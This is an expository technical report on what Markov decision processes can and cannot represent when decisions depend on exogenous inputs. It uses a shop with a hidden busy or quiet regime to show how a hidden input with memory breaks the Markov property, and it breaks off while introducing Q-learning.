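# Exogenous information in sequential decisions: what a Markov decision process can and cannot represent

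## Decisions, information and the Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. It consists of a system that is always in some state, a decision-maker who chooses actions, and the probability of each possible next state. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the model's central equation and illustrated it with a machine that wears out, whose owner must decide when to inspect it and when to replace parts. Economists, ecologists and engineers have used the model since, and it is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour using the rewards its actions bring.

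Most such systems also depend on inputs that the decision-maker does not control, such as customer demand for a shop or the weather for a wind farm. An MDP has no separate place for these inputs, and this report examines when that omission is harmless and when it makes the model wrong. An MDP can represent hidden noise that is independent from one period to the next, but not a hidden input with memory, whose past values help to predict its future values.

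### The parts of the model

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of an office robot that moves around five locations and handles the mail. A state describes the system at one point in time. In the simplest version, it records where the robot is and whether mail is waiting, which makes ten states. The actions are the things the robot can do, such as moving clockwise or counterclockwise. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

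The reward r(s,a) measures how good it is to take action a in state s. In a fuller version of the example, the robot receives 10 in each period when no mail is waiting and it carries none, and it loses 1 for any action other than staying put. The horizon is the number of periods over which the rewards count. If there is no last period, the total can grow without limit, so modellers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every period of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps, which is worth 0.86 at the start if γ = 0.99. One can also read γ as the chance that the process continues for another period.

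Mail reaches the mailroom with probability 0.2 in each period, whatever the robot does, and the MDP does not represent this event separately. A move to the next room always succeeds, so from a state with no mail waiting, the robot ends up in the next room, with mail waiting with probability 0.2 and no mail waiting with probability 0.8. Boutilier and colleagues call this an implicit-event model because the action's transition probabilities include the effect of the outside event. They defend it on the ground that a decision-maker needs only the combined effect to predict the next state.

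Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, objects that the standard notation buries the outside process in the transition probabilities, even though anyone who simulates the system has to write down a model of that process. In the mail example this is only an inconvenience, because the figure of 0.2 holds in every period regardless of what came before. If mail came in waves, yesterday's arrivals would help to predict today's, and a single number might no longer be enough to represent the process.

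### The Markov property, policies and the Bellman equation

The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about the past. Write Sₜ for the state in period t and Aₜ for the action. The Markov property is

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …, S₀, A₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

The Markov property means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history does not help predict the next state. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this property belongs to a model, not to the system it describes. If the next state depends on the last two states, a modeller can restore the property by defining a larger state that includes both.

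Bellman's machine shows why the choice of state matters. The machine has several possible sources of failure, and some failures are hidden because it keeps running while producing defective items. The owner cannot see the machine's inner condition, so Bellman defines the state as a list of counts, one for each source of failure, giving the number of items produced since the owner last examined that source. The owner can always keep these counts, and in Bellman's model the odds of failure depend on them. A hidden input with memory is a problem when the visible state contains no such substitute for it.

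A policy is a rule that turns what the decision-maker knows at the time of decision into an action. Boutilier and colleagues define its most general form as one that assigns an action to every possible history of observations and past actions. Such a policy is unwieldy because the number of histories grows with every period. If the decision-maker in an MDP sees the state and the rewards add up over time, the best action depends only on the current state and the number of the period. This simplification requires both a visible state and the Markov property. Murphy accordingly treats the MDP as a special case of the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker sees the state only through incomplete or noisy observations.

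To find the best policy one computes the value of each state, meaning the total reward that a decision-maker can expect from that state onward by acting as well as possible. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) },

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state today is the reward of today's action plus the average value of wherever that action leads, for the action that makes this total largest. With a finite horizon the calculation runs backward: set the value after the last period to zero, work out the last period, then the one before it, and so on to the first. With an infinite horizon the time index disappears and γ multiplies the sum.

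Murphy gives a small example with no randomness. A corridor of three cells leads to a goal. Moving from the third cell into the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the third cell has a value of 1, the second 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best policy is to walk towards the goal from every cell.

Exogenous information, such as demand, weather or mail, can enter the Bellman equation only through the reward r(s,a) and the transition probability p(s′|s,a). The equation uses the same p(s′|s,a) however the system reached state s.

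### The order of events in one period

Transition probabilities give the odds of the next state without describing how it comes about. A second way of writing the same kind of system fills that gap with a transition function,

s′ = f(s,a,w),

a rule that gives the next state once the input w is known. Powell's example is a stock of goods, for which f is "stock plus order minus demand, but never below zero". With 5 units in stock, an order of 3 and a demand of 6, the next stock is 2. With a demand of 10 it is 0. Control engineers usually start from this form. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces decisions under uncertainty by adding a random disturbance w to an otherwise deterministic transition function. One run of the system no longer suffices to judge a policy, because another run would bring other disturbances, so the textbook compares policies by their expected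 cost.

The transition function makes sense only together with an order of events. In each period:

1. The decision-maker observes the visible state, along with any past inputs that have come to light.
2. The decision-maker chooses an action.
3. The input arrives.
4. The state moves to f(s,a,w), and the decision-maker collects the reward.

Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) use this sequence in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*. The probability of each new input may depend on earlier inputs but not on the action just taken, and the decision-maker sees the input only when the next decision is due. The reward, r(s,a,w), may also depend on the new input w. Powell's overview *The communities of sequential decision problems* distinguishes applications that calculate the reward right after the decision from those that calculate it after the new information arrives. The second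 kind is common in trade, where the profit on an order depends on the day's sales.

Reordering the decision and the information gives a different problem. Boutilier and colleagues ask what happens if the robot reaches for the mail in the same period in which mail arrives. If the mail arrives first, the robot leaves with it; otherwise, the mail stays in the box. *On the Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Dynamic Programming and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reverses the order above, so the controller learns the noise before acting and can respond to it within the period. Notation adds to the confusion because control engineers write wₜ for the disturbance that arrives after the decision at time t, while Powell writes it as Wₜ₊₁ so that everything indexed t is known at time t.

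An input, or exogenous information, is a quantity that affects the system or the reward and that the decision-maker's actions do not influence. Definitions of exogenous information vary. In *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (2026), a disturbance counts as exogenous because it depends on neither the state nor the action. In *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2016) lets the disturbance's probabilities depend on the current state and action, but not on earlier disturbances. From here on, an input may depend on earlier inputs but not on the decision-maker's actions.

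In one variant of the robot example, mail arrives only when the box is empty. Emptying the box then changes the odds of the next arrival, so the arrivals no longer count as an input under the definition, even though the robot does not send the mail.

The order of events also limits what information a policy may use. A policy is non-anticipative if each decision relies only on information available when the decision is made. Mathematicians express this requirement as measurability, which Powell explains in plain English as the decision being a function only of information up to the present. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) gives the practical reason that nobody could carry out a policy that broke this rule.

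Sinclair and colleagues illustrate the rule with a sailor who must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. The figures are average trip durations.

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average over winds | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

The best non-anticipative policy is always to take route 2, which averages 26.5. A sailor who knew the wind beforehand would take route 1 whenever it blew from the west and would average 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 50 = 25.99. The gain is small in this case, but no policy that must choose before the wind is known can obtain it.

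### Three meanings of "unavailable"

To say that an input is unavailable at decision time can mean three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The input may occur after the decision. A sailor choosing a route has only probabilities for the wind to come, because no instrument, however good, can measure it in advance.

The input may happen before the decision maker learns of it. Mail may already be in the mailroom while the robot is in the laboratory, and the robot will find out when it gets there. Similarly, a shop whose card payments reach the books a day late does not yet know yesterday's total sales.

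In some cases, the decision-maker never sees the input. A change in the mood of a town's shoppers, for example, can drive sales for weeks without anyone measuring it, so the decision-maker has to guess at it from the sales.

An input is late if the decision-maker sees it only after the decision, whether it had not yet occurred or had occurred but not been reported. It is hidden only if the decision-maker never observes it directly. The three cases have different consequences for whether an MDP can describe the problem and for what the best policy looks like.

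### The shop

The following sections all use the same example. Each morning, a shop can take an extra delivery that costs 60. The goods bring in 100 if demand that day is high and nothing if it is low, and they do not keep until the next day. Taking the delivery therefore earns 40 when demand is high and loses 60 when it is low, while declining it earns 0.

Demand depends on a regime, which is either busy or quiet. Demand is high with probability 0.8 in the busy regime and 0.2 in the quiet regime. The regime stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and otherwise switches. The shopkeeper's deliveries don't affect the regime or the demand, so both are inputs.

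The shopkeeper decides in the morning, before the day's demand occurs, and knows by closing time whether demand was high, even on days without an extra delivery. This makes demand a late input. The regime is a hidden input. The shopkeeper knows all the probabilities above but is never told whether the current regime is busy or quiet.

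## Unseen inputs that are independent from one period to the next

If an input is independent from one period to the next, an MDP represents its effects exactly, even if the decision-maker never sees it. The input itself does not appear in the model, but its probabilities become part of the transition probabilities and average rewards.

### From a transition function to transition probabilities

Suppose the next state follows the transition function s′ = f(s,a,w), and let P(w) be the probability that the input takes the value w. From a given state and action, some values of w lead to s′ and the rest lead elsewhere. Adding up the probabilities of the values that lead to s′ gives the transition probability:

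p(s′|s,a) = Σ P(w) · 1{f(s,a,w) = s′}.

The sum is over all values of w, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

With a stock of 5 units and an order of 3, as before, a demand of 4, 6, 8 or 10 leaves a next stock of 4, 2, 0 or 0. If each demand has probability 1/4, the transition probabilities are 1/4 for a stock of 4, 1/4 for a stock of 2, and 1/2 for a stock of 0. The MDP no longer distinguishes a demand of 8 from a demand of 10, because both leave a stock of 0.

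The reward needs the same treatment. If it depends on the input, its average is r(s,a) = Σ P(w) · r(s,a,w). A demand of 10 may cost the shop more in lost sales than a demand of 8, and this average includes the difference. The Bellman equation then has two equivalent forms:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(w) · { r(s,a,w) + Vₜ₊₁(f(s,a,w)) }
= maxₐ { r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) }.

The same w determines both the reward and the next state, so the two may be correlated. The correlation doesn't matter here, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This reasoning assumes that the decision-maker wants the highest average total. Someone who also wanted to avoid very bad days would need to know how widely the rewards vary.

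The formula for p(s′|s,a) gives the probabilities for one step, but we must also show that the earlier history cannot improve on them. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) proves this for systems without actions. The current state depends only on the starting state and the earlier values of the noise. The new value of the noise is independent of all of these, so once the current state is known, the earlier history adds no information about the next state. The argument also holds for systems with actions if the policy is non-anticipative, because the action then also depends only on what came before.

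### Why averaging loses nothing

Averaging discards the particular value that w took, but no policy could have done better by using it. This follows from the principle of irrelevant information, a 1964 result by the statistician David Blackwell. The textbook chapter *Dealing with observations* describes a decision-maker who observes two things, S and Y, and chooses an action whose cost depends on S, the action and an unseen quantity W. If Y gives no information about W beyond what S gives, the decision-maker can ignore Y without loss.

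The proof is short when there are finitely many possibilities. For each value of S, some action has the lowest expected cost. Once S is known, learning Y doesn't change the probabilities of W, so it doesn't change the expected cost of any action. A rule that uses Y therefore can't do better than always choosing the lowest-cost action for S.

In an MDP, S is the visible state, Y is the rest of the past and W is the new input. The principle applies directly to the last period, so the expected reward of that period depends only on the state in which it begins. One can therefore add this expected reward to the reward of the period before, apply the principle again, and repeat this back to the first period.

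"The rest of the past" includes all earlier inputs, so the best policy is the same whether the decision-maker sees each input after the decision or never sees it. Sinclair and colleagues treat the two cases together because, when inputs are independent over time, the visible state is a sufficient basis for decisions in both. But if the shopkeeper knew today's demand in the morning, before deciding, averaging over it would waste information, and the model would have to include today's demand in the state.

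A single change to the shop makes its hidden input independent over time. Suppose that the regime is busy or quiet with probability 0.5 each morning, whatever it was the day before. Demand is then high with probability

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

independently each day, and the extra delivery is worth

0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10

on average. The goods do not keep, so nothing carries over to the next day and the MDP needs only one state. Taking the delivery has a reward of −10 in that state and declining it has a reward of 0, so the best policy is never to take it.

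Even after ten days of high demand in a row, the delivery on the eleventh morning would still be worth −10, because past sales contain no information about today's regime. A shopkeeper who could see the regime would do better, since on a busy day the delivery is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20, but no policy based on past sales can obtain any of that gain.

### Turning any MDP into a rule with independent inputs

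Conversely, every MDP is equivalent to a deterministic transition function with an independent input in each period. For example, suppose a patient is either well or ill, and a doctor either waits or treats. The table gives invented probabilities for the next period.

| State | Action | Chance of being well next | Next state if u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Wait | 0.8 | Well |
| Well | Treat | 0.9 | Well |
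| Ill | Wait | 0.3 | Ill |
| Ill | Treat | 0.6 | Well |

The inverse-distribution construction uses a random number u, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The patient is well in the next period if u is below the chance in the table, and ill otherwise. With more than two states, one divides the line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each possible next state, with length equal to that state's probability. The next state is the one whose segment contains u. Each state-action pair has its own division of the line. All the randomness is in u, which depends on neither the state nor the action.

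Sinclair and colleagues use this construction to compare what a learner knows in the two kinds of model. In an ordinary MDP, the learner knows the distribution of u but not the transition function f. In the resource problems they study, the learner knows f but not the distribution of the inputs. They prove that the two kinds of model can represent the same problems, but add that the assumptions about data differ. The learner has a record of states and actions in an ordinary MDP, and a record of the inputs themselves in the resource problems.

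Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) give a different construction, called lifting, in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They work with Exo-MDPs, which are MDPs that separate what actions affect from what they do not. In their version, a known deterministic function f updates the visible state, a second known function gives the reward, and the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

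In the lifting construction, a single input is a list of next states, with one entry for every state-action pair. For the patient, one such list is "well, well, ill, well", in the order of the table's rows. The transition function returns the entry for the current state and action. If the patient is ill and the doctor treats, it returns the fourth entry, which is "well" with probability 0.6, as in the MDP. The list is independent of the doctor's action, which only determines which entry is returned.

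If the entries are independent, the list "well, well, ill, well" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3024. Under the inverse-distribution construction, the same list occurs when u lies between 0.3 and 0.6, which has probability 0.3. Both constructions reproduce the table, so one MDP can have many transition functions.

The idea is much older for systems without actions. *Representation of Markov chains by random maps* (Jost, Kell and Rodrigues, 2012) traces it to work by Blumenthal and Corson in 1970. *Classical dilations à la Quantum Probability of Markov evolutions in discrete time* uses a version close to the lifting, in which any Markov process on N states is a mixture of the Nᴺ deterministic rules that assign a next state to each state.

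Wan and colleagues extend the idea to actions and rewards. They show that MDPs with finitely many states, actions and reward values are the same class of problems as Exo-MDPs (Theorem 1). Both are also equivalent to discrete linear mixture MDPs, in which every transition probability and average reward is a weighted sum of known quantities with unknown weights. The formula at the start of this section has that form, because the terms 1{f(s,a,w) = s′} are known once f is known, and the weights are the input probabilities P(w). Rewards with a continuous range of values would require a continuous input.

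### The size of the construction

With 2 states and 2 actions there are 4 state-action pairs, and each entry in the list can take 2 values. Ignoring rewards, the input therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible values. If the reward could also take two values, the list would need four more entries and the input would have 2⁸ = 256 possible values. In general, ignoring rewards, the number of possible lists is the number of states raised to the power of the number of state-action pairs. The office robot, with ten states and three actions, has 30 state-action pairs, so there are 10³⁰ possible lists.

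Sometimes fewer than 16 lists are enough. As u runs from 0 to 1, the patient's four outcomes change only at 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so an input with five values, one for each interval, is sufficient. But the rule for these five values depends on the patient's probabilities, so a doctor who did not know them could not write it down. The 16 lists work for every problem with two states and two actions, because the lookup rule is always the same and only the probabilities of the lists change.

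The theorem shows that writing an input into a model does not by itself restrict the problem or make it easier, because the lifting moves everything unknown about the MDP into the distribution of a huge input. The separation becomes useful when the real input is small.

Inventory problems often have this property. Suppose that stock, demand and orders each range from 0 to 9, and an order takes three periods to arrive. The state must include the current stock and three outstanding orders, which gives 10,000 possible states. With ten possible orders, there are 100,000 state-action pairs, so the lifting would need 10,000 to the power of 100,000 lists, although the actual input, demand, has only ten values.

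Wan and colleagues also show that two values of an input can count as one if they lead to the same next state and the same reward, whatever the current state and action. In the shop, the day's input could be a pair, regime and demand, with four possible values. Only demand affects what the shop earns, so two values are enough.

### Powell's complaint about the formalism

Converting f to p(s′|s,a) can take a lot of computation, which is the basis of Powell's complaint that the MDP formalism hides the input in the transition probabilities. An MDP requires a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. In the inventory example, that is a billion entries, although at most ten of the 10,000 entries for each state and action are nonzero. Ten demand probabilities and a one-line rule for the next stock contain the same information.

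Even a single entry can be hard to compute if the input has many components. Powell gives the example of all the riders who call a taxi company in a 15-minute period. If a city has 20 districts with between 0 and 9 calls each, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs to average over. It is still easy to calculate the next state for one state, one action and one set of calls.

Researchers often avoid the table by simulating the system with f and a model of w. Powell objects that the published model still contains only p(s′|s,a), so it does not match the software, which causes confusion. He cites lecture slides that define a problem in the standard MDP notation but switch to a transition function when they reach an inventory example.

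Powell's remaining objection is that the MDP notation does not prompt people to think about how to model the uncertain input, which he considers a critical and difficult part of any such problem. This seems to be the most serious of his three objections. Writing p(s′|s,a) assumes that, given the current state and action, the past does not help to predict the input, but the notation does not draw attention to that assumption.

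Powell has since stated the complaint more strongly, writing in *A Universal Framework for Sequential Decision Problems* (INFORMS, 2023) that the table of transition probabilities "can never be computed" and has no counterpart in software. This goes too far, since the table is easy to compute for the patient or the office robot. His earlier wording, "almost never computable", is closer to the truth for large applications.

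Powell shows that using an MDP can make modelling and computation harder, but he does not identify any decision problem with independent inputs that an MDP cannot represent. This is consistent with his claim in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) that any properly modelled sequential decision problem is Markovian. His alternative model, in which the input is one of five explicit elements, describes many of the same problems better.

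The complaint is also weaker when nobody knows the mechanism. A doctor may know how often patients recover under a treatment without knowing what determines whether a particular patient recovers. The lifting would supply an input, but that input would be a list of next states that doesn't correspond to anything in the patient's body. The transition probabilities are the natural description in such a case.

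### The exact conditions

The equivalence requires the input to be independent over time and independent of past states and actions. To find the best policy, the decision-maker must also know the input's distribution or be able to learn it.

The shop's delivery is worth −10 regardless of the past only because the shopkeeper knows that the chance of high demand is 0.5. The delivery breaks even at a chance of 0.6, so a shopkeeper who is unsure whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.7 should look at past sales, which help to tell the two apart. After 200 days, the observed share of high-demand days will typically differ from the true chance by only about 0.035.

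The shopkeeper can collect this evidence without taking any deliveries, because demand is visible by closing time and does not depend on deliveries. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) says more generally that every recorded run of an Exo-MDP gives unbiased information about all policies. If the input stays hidden, a learner can still find a good policy from the states and rewards, and Wan and colleagues prove how much longer this can take.

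Independence from past states and actions fails if the decision-maker's earlier choices affect the input. Suppose that customers who find an empty shelf stay away for a month. Demand then depends on last month's orders, which today's stock does not reveal. An MDP can still handle dependence on the current state and action alone, because P(w|s,a) can replace P(w) in the formula. The mail that arrives only when the box is empty is an example, although it no longer counts as an input.

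Inputs are independent over time if earlier inputs do not help to predict the next one. Their distribution can still change from period to period. If Saturdays are busier than Mondays, the transition probabilities can differ by day, or the state can include the day of the week.

Wan and colleagues tested learning algorithms designed for independent demand on inventory problems in which each period's demand depended on the previous period's. When the dependence was moderate, an algorithm given past demand matched the cost of the optimal policy after 500 rounds of training, and one given only past sales came within 6% of it. When the dependence was strong, their costs were 10% and 14% above the optimum, respectively. The margins of error were around 5%, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that moderate dependence raises costs only slightly.

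The original shop does not meet the condition, because a regime usually lasts for several days. Its demand is also high on half of all days in the long run, so taking a delivery every morning still loses 10 a day on average. But yesterday's demand now helps to predict today's.

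## Why a hidden input with memory breaks the Markov property

An MDP on the visible state is correct if it gives the right probability of each next state, and the right average reward, after every history that ends in the current state. When a hidden input has memory, two histories can end in the same visible state but lead to different probabilities for the next state. The MDP has only one set of probabilities for that visible state, so it is wrong for at least one of the two histories.

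### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The input affects the next visible state or the reward.
2. The input's past helps to predict its future.
3. The visible state leaves out some of what the visible past reveals about the coming input.

Let h be the visible past, meaning all visible states and actions so far, together with any inputs that have come to light. By premises 2 and 3, there are two such histories, h₁ and h₂, that end in the same state s but give different probabilities for the next input w. The chance of reaching s′ after a history h is

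p(s′|h,a) = Σ P(w|h) · 1{f(s,a,w) = s′}.

This is the formula for independent inputs, with P(w|h) in place of P(w). By premise 1, the difference between P(w|h₁) and P(w|h₂) changes this sum or the average reward for at least one action. The premise has to hold for the inputs whose probabilities differ, because shifting probability between inputs with the same effect changes neither the sum nor the average reward. An MDP on the visible state must use the same p(s′|s,a) and r(s,a) after both histories, so it is wrong after at least one of them.

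Errors in the reward matter as much as errors in the transitions. If the shopkeeper's MDP has a single state, its only transition is from that state back to itself, which is always right. But its average reward of −10 for a delivery is wrong on a morning after several days of high demand. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set two conditions for a summary of the past to serve as the state of an MDP. It must predict both the reward and its own next value just as well as the whole past does.

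The regime and yesterday's demand together have the Markov property, but the shopkeeper sees only the demand. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats a problem with an unseen input as a POMDP, and the same problem with a visible Markov input as an MDP.

### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose the regime only determines whether customers pay by card or in cash. It is hidden and has memory, but it affects neither demand nor profit, so Premise 1 fails and an MDP that ignores the regime is correct.

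In the previous section's version of the shop, the regime is independent from one day to the next, so premise 2 fails and an MDP is correct. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for hidden states in general. If the system always enters the states that look alike in the same fixed proportions, the problem is equivalent to an MDP.

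Premise 3 can fail in two ways. First, the visible state may already contain all the useful information. For example, suppose a second shop has no regime, and its demand is high with probability 0.644 after a high day and 0.356 after a low day, regardless of earlier days. Its demand has memory, but an MDP with yesterday's demand as the state represents it exactly.

Second, the visible past may contain no information about the input. For an absentee owner who never learns the sales figures, the chance of high demand is 0.5 every morning, so an MDP with one state is correct, even though the regime has memory and affects the profit.

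### The shop with one and two days of memory

Now take the original shop, with yesterday's demand as the visible state. In the long run the regime is busy on half of all days, and demand is high on half of all days. The chance that a high day was busy is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. The regime persists with probability 0.9, so on the morning after a high day it is busy with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

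and demand is high with probability

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

After a low day, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.26 for a busy regime and 0.356 for high demand. These match the odds given for the second shop, so nobody could tell the two shops apart by comparing each day only with the day before.

The delivery is worth 100 times the chance of high demand, minus 60. That is 4.4 after a high day and −24.4 after a low one. The best policy with one day of memory is to take the delivery after high days only. Half of all mornings follow a high day, so the average gain is 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2 per day.

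A shopkeeper who also remembers the day before yesterday can do better. Suppose that both days were high. The chance of a busy regime was 0.74 yesterday morning, and yesterday's high demand raises it to 0.74 × 0.8 / 0.644 = 0.919. Allowing for a switch overnight, it is 0.919 × 0.9 + 0.081 × 0.1 = 0.835 today. The chance of high demand is then

0.835 × 0.8 + 0.165 × 0.2 = 0.701.

If demand was low the day before yesterday, the calculation starts from 0.26 instead of 0.74. Yesterday's high demand raises this to 0.26 × 0.8 / 0.356 = 0.584. It becomes 0.567 overnight, so the chance of high demand today is 0.540.

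| Last two days | Share of mornings | Chance of high demand | Value of the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.322 | 0.701 | 10.1 |
| Low, high | 0.178 | 0.540 | −6.0 |
| High, low | 0.178 | 0.460 | −14.0 |
| Low, low | 0.322 | 0.299 | −30.1 |

The first two rows have the same visible state, "yesterday was high", but the delivery is profitable only in the first. The MDP's figure of 0.644 is the average of 0.701 and 0.540, weighted by how often each case occurs, and it is wrong for both. Taking the delivery only after two high days earns 0.322 × 10.1, or about 3.3 per day, which is about 50% more than with one day of memory.

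Knowing only the last two days is not enough either. Suppose they were low, then high. If the day before them was high, the chance of another high day is 0.621, and the delivery makes money. If it was low, the chance is 0.472, and the delivery loses money.

No fixed number of days is enough. Two histories can agree on the last k days and differ on the day before those. After that earlier day, a busy regime is more likely in one history than in the other. Each shared day changes both probabilities, but in the calculation above a higher starting probability always gives a higher result, so the two never become equal.

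The shop's demand is a hidden Markov process, a series of noisy readings of an unseen Markov process. Such a series is generically not Markov, according to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), and *Measure Concentration of Hidden Markov Processes* adds that it may not become Markov no matter how many past readings are included. *Many Roads to Synchrony* (2010) defines the Markov order as the number of past observations needed to predict as well as the infinite past does. This order ranges from zero to infinity for hidden Markov models, and it is infinite for the shop's demand.

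The error shrinks quickly in the shop. If two histories share one final high day and differ on the day before, their chances of high demand differ by 0.161. The difference is 0.054 with two shared high days and 0.015 with three.

### Wrong values from the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation on the visible state gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Take the policy of accepting the delivery after high days, with a discount factor of 0.9. The equation becomes

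V(high) = 4.4 + 0.9 × {0.644 · V(high) + 0.356 · V(low)}
V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × {0.356 · V(high) + 0.644 · V(low)},

and its solution is V(high) = 25.0 and V(low) = 19.0. The true values are 38.1 and 5.9.

The equation is wrong from the second day onward. On a morning after a high day, it gives tomorrow's expected gain as 0.644 × 4.4 = 2.8. But if today is also high, tomorrow's delivery will follow two high days and be worth 10.1, so the expected gain is actually 0.644 × 10.1 = 6.5. Knowledge of the regime fades by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each day, so the expected gain k days ahead (k ≥ 1) is 2.2 + 5.4 × 0.8ᵏ after a high day and 2.2 − 5.4 × 0.8ᵏ after a low one. Discounting and adding these gains gives 4.4 + 19.8 + 13.9 = 38.1 after a high day and 0 + 19.8 − 13.9 = 5.9 after a low one.

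This error does not worsen the choice of deliveries, because a delivery affects only the day it arrives. It would matter for a decision with lasting consequences. If a buyer offered 30 for the shop on the morning after a high day, a shopkeeper who trusted the equation would sell, although keeping the shop is worth at least 38.1.

More data would not correct the values. Temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), is a standard way to estimate them from experience. It repeatedly moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that with hidden states TD(0) converges to the solution of the Bellman equation on the visible state. In the shop, that solution gives the wrong values, 25.0 and 19.0. A Monte Carlo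 method, which averages the total rewards that followed each visit to a state, would converge to 38.1 and 5.9.

Allen and colleagues use the difference between these two kinds of estimate to detect hidden states. They prove that the difference is zero in every MDP, and that if any policy produces a difference, almost every policy does. The test can fail when a problem is perfectly symmetric. In one of their examples, an agent sees two colours in turn and must then choose according to whether they match. The rewards balance exactly, so both estimates are zero for every visible state. Adding one bit of randomly chosen memory was almost always enough to reveal a difference.

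### Apparent probabilities that depend on the policy

A modeller who estimates p(s′|s,a) from data obtains an average over the values of the hidden input. Write x for the hidden input's current value and μ for the policy that produced the data. If μ uses only the visible state, the average is

p̂(s′|s,a) = Σ P_μ(x|s) · p(s′|s,a,x),

where the sum runs over all values of x, and P_μ(x|s) is the share of visits to state s on which the hidden input was x. The actions do not affect the input, but they do affect which visible states occur together with which inputs.

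For example, suppose the shop also has a shelf for a single item, which sells whenever demand is high. The visible state is whether the shelf is full in the morning. If the shopkeeper refills an empty shelf every night, the shelf is always full in the morning, so seeing it full gives no information about the regime. The item on a full shelf then sells with probability 0.5. If the shopkeeper instead tosses a coin each night to decide whether to refill an empty shelf, the shelf stays full longer in quiet periods. A full shelf is then evidence of a quiet regime, and the apparent chance of a sale falls to 0.455, even though neither the customers nor the regime has changed.

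In an MDP, the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, so an analyst can estimate them under one policy and use them to evaluate another. If there is a hidden input with memory, those estimates may be wrong for the second policy. The error can be larger if the person who chose the recorded actions knew more than the visible state, because the actions then also contain information about the hidden input.

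### Policies without memory

Even if no MDP on the visible state is correct, one might still look for the best memoryless policy, a fixed rule that acts on the visible state alone. Singh and colleagues show how badly such a rule can do. In their example, two states look identical. In each state, one action earns R and moves the system to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves the system where it is. The action that earns R in one state loses R in the other. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted rewards are as follows.

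| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| See the state and choose the right action | 10 |
| Alternate between the actions, with an unlucky start | 8 |
| Toss a coin each time | 0 |
| Always choose the same action, with a lucky start | −8 |

Always choosing the same action succeeds at most once, after which the system is stuck and loses 1 in every period. The coin toss avoids this and is the best memoryless policy here. In an MDP, by contrast, some deterministic rule is always at least as good as any random one. Alternating is far better than the coin toss but requires remembering the previous action or counting the periods. The loss from always choosing the same action is 2γR/(1−γ), which grows without limit as R grows, even though only two states look alike.

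In this example the actions change the hidden state, so it is not an input. But an input can also make randomising worthwhile. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors and stays there until someone finds it. A visitor may open one door per period but cannot remember which doors were empty. With a discount factor of 0.9, always opening the left door is worth 0.5, because the visitor never finds a prize on the right. Tossing a coin each time is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.91. A visitor who could remember would open the other door second, which is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

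Randomising does not help in the shop, because taking the delivery on a random half of the mornings after a high day earns half as much as taking it on all of them.

Sinha and Mahajan explain these effects by comparing a forgetful decision-maker to a team. Someone who acts today without knowing what they knew yesterday is like a colleague who has not received yesterday's information. The problem is therefore one of decentralised control, which standard MDP methods do not solve. Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, a result that *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits to Littman, so no efficient general method is known.

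### What Q-learning finds

Q-learning is a widely used algorithm for learning a policy directly from experience. For each state and action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In an MDP, it converges to the right values under any data policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

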